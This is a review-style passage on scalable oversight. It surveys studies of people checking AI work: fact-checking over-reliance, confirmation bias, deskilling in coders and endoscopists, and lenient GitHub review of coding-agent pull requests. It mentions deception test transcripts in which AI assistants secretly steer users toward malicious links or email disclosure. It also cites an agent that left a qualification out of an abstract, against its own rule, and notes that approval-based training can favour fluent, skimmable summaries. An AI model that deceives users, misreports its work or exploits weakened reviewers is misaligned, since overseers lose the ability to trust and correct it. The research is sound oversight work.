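Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the coding agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. Researchers who study scalable oversight try to make better use of such help. In scalable oversight, people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with help from those systems or others, with the aim of judging work they could not judge alone.

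An AI assistant can make people much more accurate even when their final check adds no accuracy beyond the assistant's own. If a reviewer is right 85% of the time with an AI assistant, and the assistant alone is also right 85% of the time, accepting all of the assistant's judgments would be just as accurate. An experiment therefore has to compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the AI alone.

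### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made this comparison with an AI fact-checker built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested it on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written to real users. For each sentence, the fact-checker listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. Three trained human fact-checkers supplied the correct answers by majority vote.

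The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues also hired 475 people online, whom they had not selected for skill at fact-checking, to rate the sentences without help. Individually these people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix to the paper puts the majority vote at 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was correct on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. When Jain and colleagues used the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, a gain of only about 30 correct verdicts out of 1,918. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

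These percentages imply that the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. No person looked at those sentences under this arrangement, so even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending those sentences to people as well would not have helped, because the human majority vote was right on about 82% of them and the AI on about 92%. In a later round, people with AI assistance rated every sentence and were still no more accurate than the AI.

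### Which kinds of help caused over-reliance

Jain and colleagues next compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. One group saw only the AI's search results, another saw everything the AI had produced, and the rest saw various parts of it. In a version called debate, the AI argued for both possible verdicts.

Only one form of AI help made people significantly more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences. It showed them the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy was 73.3% with this help and 67.3% without any help. The table shows where the improvement came from. The last figure is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy.

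| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. The AI was right on 60% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

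Three of the nine forms caused over-reliance, meaning that people who saw them did significantly worse on the AI's errors than people without help. Two showed the verdicts with the quotations and reasoning, one with a confidence score and one without. The third showed only the overall verdict and the confidence score. The verdict by itself also lowered accuracy on the AI's errors, but not significantly. Debate and search results alone neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them. The debate version contained twice as much text as any other.

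A lack of warnings is unlikely to explain why people over-relied on the AI. The instructions said that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, and a label beside each verdict said that it could be incorrect. People also spent longer on each sentence with every form of assistance than with none, although they must have spent some of that time reading what the AI had written.

Jain and colleagues also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy, which is close to the test that would separate sensible sampling from complacency. Among unassisted people, those offered the bonus took more time and were more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% versus 61.4%). With the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also took more time but still over-relied on the AI. If they had deferred only to save effort, the bonus should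 have reduced their deference.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. They counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good quotations, so people who saw only the quotations may still have had everything they needed. The experiment therefore shows that a bad conclusion can keep people from using good evidence well, but shows much less about how they handle bad evidence. A reviewer of the wetland paper would have good evidence and a bad conclusion, because the control results in the folder were accurate but the abstract was misleading.

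### Why the help stopped helping

To get enough votes on each sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotations, and let people from the earlier rounds take part again. The majority vote was now correct on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts brought total accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences that no person had seen.

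The two-point improvement over the first round may reflect practice as well as assistance, because many of the raters had practised by then. In a later round, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. Using their majority vote for the difficult sentences gave a total accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% with search results and quotations, so the assistance added almost nothing. It is hard to say exactly how much of the earlier gain came from practice because the number of votes per sentence changed between rounds.

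A plausible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find the evidence themselves. Unassisted individuals had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the difficult sentences, which is about as well as less practised people did with the quotations. Some of this improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

The AI was still right about only 60% of these sentences, so following it would lower the accuracy of someone who is right 74% of the time more than that of someone who is right 67% of the time. In this round, people who saw everything, including the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those with no help. An organisation that tests an AI assistant on new reviewers could therefore keep using it long after it has begun to make them less accurate.

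### A wider test with harder questions

Rishub Jain also led a follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It covered expert-level science questions, logic puzzles, long stories, web research and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. More than 420 people, none recruited for expertise in the subjects, answered the questions without its help.

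People added very little to the AI's accuracy in this study. On the 952 questions used for the final comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority vote 49.9%. The best way of combining the two reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to show that a gain of this size was real.

On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have added nearly nine points, more than Xu and colleagues gained. They chose based on the AI's confidence, and the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

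On the deception transcripts, the part of the study closest to a safety review, the AI's confidence predicted whether its verdicts were right no better than chance. In one set of 60 transcripts, where some of the assistants were secretly steering the user, people judged about 50 correctly and the AI about 49, but their mistakes hardly overlapped. People noticed when the assistant was trying to get a researcher's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links. Reviewers in this position could correct many of the AI's errors if they knew which verdicts to doubt.

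### Two suggested answers or a set of subtasks

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance on questions where the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI divided each question into subtasks and answered them. People then answered the subtasks the AI was unsure about, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one.

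| Assistance | Accuracy on 46 questions the AI got right | Accuracy on 76 questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the increase was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the suggestions led to over-reliance.

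The averages alone do not establish this. Where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions did no worse than people who worked alone. Unassisted accuracy was 19%, so most of them could not have rejected the wrong answer anyway. The two increases also may not differ, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference.

Better evidence comes from individual questions. Xu and colleagues collected assisted answers on 191 questions. On 15 of these, the unassisted majority was right, but both suggestions were wrong and so was the assisted majority. Many of the 15 were web-research questions that a careful person could answer alone. On another 18 questions, people answered correctly even though both suggestions were wrong, often because one suggestion was close to the truth and checking it led them to the answer. Xu and colleagues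 think the effort of checking explains both results, because a suggestion helps when it makes the right answer easier to verify and does harm when accepting it is easier than doing the work.

The subtasks produced no such gap between the AI's right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people answering the subtasks without seeing the AI's answers. But they describe an interface that displays the AI's proposed answer with each subtask, so this explanation is doubtful. The subtasks may have produced no gap because they didn't help overall.

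Subtasks did help with some web research questions that required several separate facts. On 20 such questions, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks, 45% without help and 30% for the AI alone. The method failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

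A person can do every subtask well and still miss an error like this, because the AI selects what she examines. An AI-prepared checklist for the wetland paper might likewise include whether the figures reproduce and whether the agent ran its controls, but omit whether the controls contradict the abstract.

### An earlier success and a simpler explanation

The results look less encouraging than those of a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by questioning the model closely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler strategy, in which people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the model's.

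An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the AI is right about 60% of the questions whether or not she knows the answer. She answers the ones she knows and accepts the AI's answer to the rest, which gives

20% + 80% × 60% = 68%.

She beats the AI by eight points without evaluating any of its answers. With a better AI that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy is right 96% of the time, a gain of one point. She gains nothing if the AI already knows everything she knows.

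On the factual questions that Recchia and colleagues examined, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model fewer messages, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. Participants were right most often when they sent none. This fits the simple strategy, but people may also have asked more about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. The pattern did not appear in a second task about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the text and so could rarely have known the answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably explains part of the original success.

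A longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an attempt to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. They gave 192 people questions that few of them could answer, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's own first answers. People who had also read the model's arguments for both sides did better when its first answer was wrong, but no better overall.

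### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on the same subjects. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers told them that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

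Participants were right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Their research, which took up to about 1,700 hours in total, did not on average improve on the AI's answers. The guidance may have failed because it was often poor. Specialists reviewed the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

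On average, the research also made participants more confident in the AI's wrong answers. They were not deferring completely, because they became more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Many treated finding nothing against the AI's answer as support for it. One who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Someone who researches an AI's answer and finds nothing wrong can reasonably become more confident in it. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research would expose 30% of its errors without casting doubt on any right answer. Finding nothing wrong should then raise a person's confidence from 75% to 81%. But people who find an error should lose all confidence in the answer. Average confidence in wrong answers rose in the experiment, whereas under these assumptions it should have fallen to about 57%.

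Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Sources may instead have misled participants in the same way they misled the AI, making the errors hard for both to catch. Comparing participants with people who never saw the AI's answers would help separate these explanations, but the study had only ten such people, recruited separately as a rough reference.

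These participants could not tell when the AI was wrong, even though they examined each question for far longer than most people would spend on a routine approval.

### Reliance that builds up over time

Someone who approves AI research for months has time to develop habits that a short experiment would not reveal. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on this, in which people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems designed to support deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

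If this is right, an AI assistant could look successful in its first weeks but weaken the check later. But Spatola was writing for policymakers, and his summary gives no sample sizes, tasks or error rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not any estimate of its size. It also doesn't show whether people had stopped looking closely or had lost some of their ability to recognise errors. Testing the same people again without the AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

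Spatola's result is compatible with the DeepMind study's finding that people became better at fact-checking with practice. Those people still did worse when they saw the AI's full output, so it continued to influence them despite their improved skill.

### Experts, whole papers and rare errors

None of these experiments used expert judges. Recchia and colleagues chose non-experts because they wanted to study people who know less than the AI they supervise. A surgeon might have rejected many of the wrong answers about surgery immediately. Expertise did not fully protect the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI, but it could change how much people add to the AI's verdict. The DeepMind study used trained fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key, so it could not compare the fact-checkers' accuracy with the AI's.

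The participants also judged small pieces of work. In the DeepMind study they rated about 14 sentences an hour with assistance, and in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues they chose between two answers. Somebody had already picked out the claim to check. A person who reviews a 30-page paper has to decide which of its hundreds of statements to question, and may not question the one that matters. Xu and colleagues used long stories, but each came with a specific question.

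Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be in work that a good verifier had already checked. The AI was wrong about 25% of the questions in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 40% of the difficult sentences in the DeepMind study and 62% of the difficult questions that Xu and colleagues used to compare kinds of assistance. People who see that many errors have good reason to stay alert. Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure keeps errors frequent, which may protect people from the low-prevalence effect, but they then don't see the AI's confident errors. About one in 13 of the DeepMind fact-checker's confident verdicts was wrong.

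## Whether approving AI work weakens the ability to judge it

The experiments so far mostly treated each person's ability as fixed. A reviewer who approves AI research for years may lose some of her ability to judge it, because she no longer does the work that taught her how.

Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about automation in general in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As da Silva, Du and Eyal summarize it in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026), she showed that automation leaves operators to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the skills to deal with them.

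In the invented example of 1,000 results, if the reviewer reads 12 results a day, for half an hour each, she finds an error about once a week without the verifier and about once every ten weeks with it. She reads as much as before but has far fewer chances to learn what an error looks like.

### A loop through training

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how this decline could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its explanation reads fluently. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. The next plan will then be even easier to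 approve without scrutiny.

In the earlier example of training on approval, a reviewer noticed 70 of an AI system's 100 errors, and 37 remained after training. If years of approving AI work have weakened her judgment so that she notices only 50, then 55 remain, including 50 that she can't see.

Some evidence for the second half of the loop comes from the experiment in which training on human feedback made a model more convincing but no better at its tasks. Nobody had shown that the judges' skills had declined, so this half would operate even if reviewers lost no ability. The first half, in which using AI makes people worse judges, needs separate evidence. Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential" and report no experiment that tests all of it.

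Much of the cited evidence concerns people who have the AI's answer in front of them, such as users who take fluent writing or a list of citations as a sign of accuracy. A person can do that and still judge well without the AI, so researchers must test people without it to show that the ability itself has declined.

Reviewers' ability to judge AI work could suffer in three ways. A novice who has always worked with AI may never learn what a null control is for. An expert may fall out of practice and stop noticing when a study misuses one. Or an expert may keep the skill but lose track of the project. For instance, a reviewer who hadn't followed the wetland study might not know that the agent had broken its own rule when it left the qualification out of the abstract.

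### Developers learning a new library

The evidence is strongest for novices. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew the library, Trio, which is used for asynchronous programming in Python, where a program starts one task while it waits for another to finish.

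Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. The researchers had announced the quiz in advance but also encouraged people to work as fast as they could.

The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin report that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

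Anthropic suggests that the hand-coders learned to debug because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The results within the AI group fit this idea. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
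| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the hand-coders, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The four people who used the AI as a verifier, the habit closest to relying on pass reports, scored lowest. But four is a small group, and people chose how to use the AI, so the engineers who asked it to find their bugs may have been the ones who were struggling.

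The quiz came immediately after the task, so the study can't show whether the gap lasts. Participants also weren't asked to review AI-written work, so we don't know how many more errors the hand-coders would have caught.

Other studies of learners are more encouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with Codex, an early code-writing model, did about as well as others on later tests without it, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. Their training included modifying code by hand, which may have given them the practice that Shen and Tamkin's heaviest AI users lacked. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on measures of quality, but their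 study covered only six doctors.

These results can be reconciled if AI harms learning when it replaces practice but not when it accompanies it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this distinction in a study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them has learned anything. Yao finds patterns consistent with the idea that tests without AI screen out people who use it instead of practicing, but not people who use it alongside practice. The study had to infer AI use from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt, which people also do when they improve.

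### Doctors whose AI was switched off

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centres then used the system on some days but not on others.

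The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

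However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since their screening work had stopped, but they were probably seeing a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried.

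Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already made the doctors worse at the comparison examinations without it. But if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both have fallen too.

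Although the study covered 1,443 examinations, about two-thirds of the fall came from five of the 19 doctors. The detection rate of these five, who were the only women, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a doctor could still recognise an adenoma if she looked at it, but she would examine the bowel less carefully. A research reviewer with the same problem would check work less carefully, and she could recover much faster than one who had forgotten how to tell good work from bad.

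A later trial is consistent with a quick recovery. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

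Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The harm may therefore be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss either, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

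People often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study of essay writing, in this debate. Bodkin and colleagues report its finding that people who used a language model remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study for reduced connectivity between brain regions while people wrote with the model. The reduced connectivity could mean only that people were making less effort, as expected when a machine does some of the writing. The memory finding is relevant to whether people know what they have approved. However, the participants were not reviewing research, and neither finding shows whether they could still write or judge an essay without the model.

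### Losing track of the project

An expert can lose track of a project much faster than she loses a skill, because she only has to stop reading the work. Several AI researchers have said publicly that they no longer read the code their systems write. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who has days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

Surveys suggest developers worry that relying on AI weakens their ability to judge its work. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge of working with AI, and the same share named loss of skills. Respondents may not have experienced the challenges they named, and people who don't understand their code may not realise it. In the same study, 19 of 20 interviewees said they made sure they understood an unfamiliar task before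 delegating it. One interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting AI-written code without adequate review.

This form of decline is the easiest to believe, but little experimental evidence supports it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest to testing it, because it covered concepts that participants had used in their own code minutes earlier. But those participants were new to the Trio library, so a low score could mean either that they hadn't learned the library or that they hadn't understood what their program did.

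An experiment could test whether experts who supervise an AI lose their skill at finding errors or only lose track of their own projects. It would compare two groups of experts who started out equally skilled, one that had built its projects by hand and one that had supervised an AI. Both groups would search for planted errors in their own projects and in a project that was new to everyone. If the supervisors had lost skill, they would find fewer errors than the other group in both projects. If they had only lost track, they would find fewer in their own project but just as many in the new one. In that case, a good briefing before each approval might solve most of the problem, but a briefing would not restore lost skill.

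### How much understanding is enough

Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. As Bodkin and colleagues explain it, human oversight declines as automation increases, and it becomes empty once people's understanding drops below the threshold. Lin and colleagues suggest that organisations regularly test people's comprehension without AI and step in when it is too low. Bodkin and colleagues build their proposal for comprehension audits on this idea.

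Nobody appears to have measured where the threshold is, and it may vary between projects, so a reviewer who is good enough for one could be far from good enough for another. Suppose a laboratory will tolerate one silent error in every 1,000 results it relies on. If the verifier lets through two per 1,000, the reviewer has to catch half of them. If it lets through 20, she has to catch 95%. She also has to catch 95% if the verifier lets through two per 1,000 but the laboratory will tolerate only one in 10,000.

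A sharp threshold is more plausible for a single kind of error. Someone who doesn't know what a null control is for will miss nearly every misuse of one, while someone who does know may catch most of them. But a reviewer has to catch many kinds of error, and she may be above the threshold for some and below it for others. Her overall catch rate would then fall gradually as she forgot things, with no obvious point at which she should stop approving.

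A comprehension test would also have to predict how many of an AI's errors a person would catch. Researchers could model such a test on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, but a score of 50% on that quiz does not show how many errors the person would miss. Researchers would have to give the same people a quiz and some AI work seeded with errors, then check whether those who scored higher on the quiz also caught more of the errors.

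### Which skills a reviewer can afford to lose

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

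People less worried about deskilling can point to new skills that replace the old ones. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that they learned fewer new programming languages when they worked with AI. The study argues that they are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents instead. It also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, although many people expected it to become more important once AI was writing the code. These results are based on the engineers' own impressions, and the study didn't test whether their skills had improved.

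Whether the exchange is safe depends on which errors people used to catch with the old skill. A mathematician who works in Lean can safely get worse at checking every line of a proof, because the kernel does that for her, but she still needs to be good at reading formal statements. Similarly, the reviewer of the wetland paper doesn't need to be able to recompute its tables, but she needs to know what the shuffled embeddings imply.

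Skill at directing AI agents doesn't replace the knowledge needed to judge their work. Suppose a researcher has forgotten how null controls work but is very good at questioning an AI reviewer. She asks whether the controls support the claim, and the AI answers that they do. Her approval then depends on the AI's answer, so it isn't an independent judgment, however well she phrased the question.

Not everyone has to keep every skill. Most mathematicians have never inspected Lean's kernel, and a laboratory could likewise rely on a few people who can judge research unaided and who check the AI reviewers for everyone else. Confidence in all the automated checks would then rest on those few, and they would need successors. Da Silva and colleagues worry that young scientists who start out in automated laboratories may never learn to tell when a result looks wrong. They argue that experienced researchers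 can do this because they spent years doing experiments by hand. Their article is an opinion piece and reports no measurements, but Shen and Tamkin's results suggest the concern is reasonable.

The unaided raters in the DeepMind study had to find evidence and reach a verdict on every sentence, and they seem to have improved with practice. A reviewer who checks AI research the same way may keep or even improve her skill, but one who just reads the pass report and approves gets no such practice. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight degrades the overseer is therefore more plausible for people who have already stopped examining the work than for those who still do.

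## What code reviewers do and what they say they do

Records of real code reviews don't list all the errors in the code, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them. But they cover thousands of decisions by people whose own projects were at stake, which no laboratory can match. Most of the records come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review one another's proposed changes, called pull requests. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment, and the site keeps the text and time of every review.

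### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become more lenient as they review more AI-written code. It uses pull requests that coding agents such as Copilot, Devin and Codex submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects in 2025. It follows the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

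Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The rates are low because more than half of the reviews contained only comments. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

The study also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This larger increase in approvals may partly reflect differences between reviewers rather than changes in how each person reviews. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, while 52 wrote at least 50 each. If the groups depend on the raw number of earlier reviews, the last group contains only the most active reviewers, who may have been lenient from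 the start. The comparison of early and late periods avoids this problem because every reviewer appears in both.

Reviewers also wrote less as they gained experience. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last, and the average number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments.

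Yet the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in the queue, so if a pull request arrives in the evening and the reviewer spends five minutes on it the next morning, the whole night counts. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests waited longer and then received less active attention, but they had no measure of how long anybody spent reading.

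### The comparison with human pull requests

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent-written code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June the order had reversed. The approval rate for agent-written code was about ten points higher, and the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%.

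General leniency therefore can't explain the increase. But the comparison is between groups of reviews, and only 26 people had reviewed enough agent pull requests in both periods to compare each person's reviews over time. The mix of work may also have changed. If teams gave agents more of the routine changes and left people with the harder ones, approval rates for agents' and people's pull requests would have moved in opposite directions even if every reviewer's standards stayed the same. Yu and colleagues found that the typical agent pull request did not get smaller, but changes can become more routine without getting smaller.

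### Why the reviewers may have been right to trust

Approvals may have risen simply because the agents got better. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. The person who reviews an agent's pull request is often the one who asked for it, so reviewers may also have learned to write clearer instructions and received code that deserved approval more often.

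Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour habituation, in which people inspect less after a series of good experiences. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was rational would approve more but inspect just as closely, so she would not comment less. But in Lijo's model of reading time, a reviewer should read less as errors become rarer.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of inspection, because it depends on how many problems there are to comment on. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 200 problems, and a reviewer comments on half of them, leaving 100 comments. If she later leaves only 79 comments on another 100 pull requests, she may have noticed about 40% of 200 problems, or half of 158. The records would be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, somebody would have to search the approved code for errors that the reviewer missed.

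### Whether anyone looks at all

Yu and colleagues studied pull requests that somebody reviewed, but many receive no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis of GitHub records, in which more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

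Agarwal and colleagues point out that oversight seems to be getting stronger, which is the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe. But the two studies barely overlap in time, and both trends could occur together. If a project starts requiring approval for every agent pull request, fewer will go unreviewed, and some of the new reviews will be quick approvals given only to satisfy the rule.

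The figures also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the task, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if we count that developer as an independent reviewer, and less if we count them as the author. The developer did not write the code and may examine it with fresh eyes, but would find it hard to notice that the request itself was a mistake.

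Other studies of GitHub offer mixed evidence on how closely people review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers would normally need more scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. The study interprets this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. However, such comments can be instructions to the agent, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that bot comments can inflate apparent review effort.

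### Review at AI developers

Bodkin and colleagues examined projects closer to this subject, the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They also counted reviewers' comments on specific lines, per thousand lines changed.

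They sorted the pull requests into three groups. The first came from 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Pull requests from everyone else were split into those with detectable traces of AI and those without.

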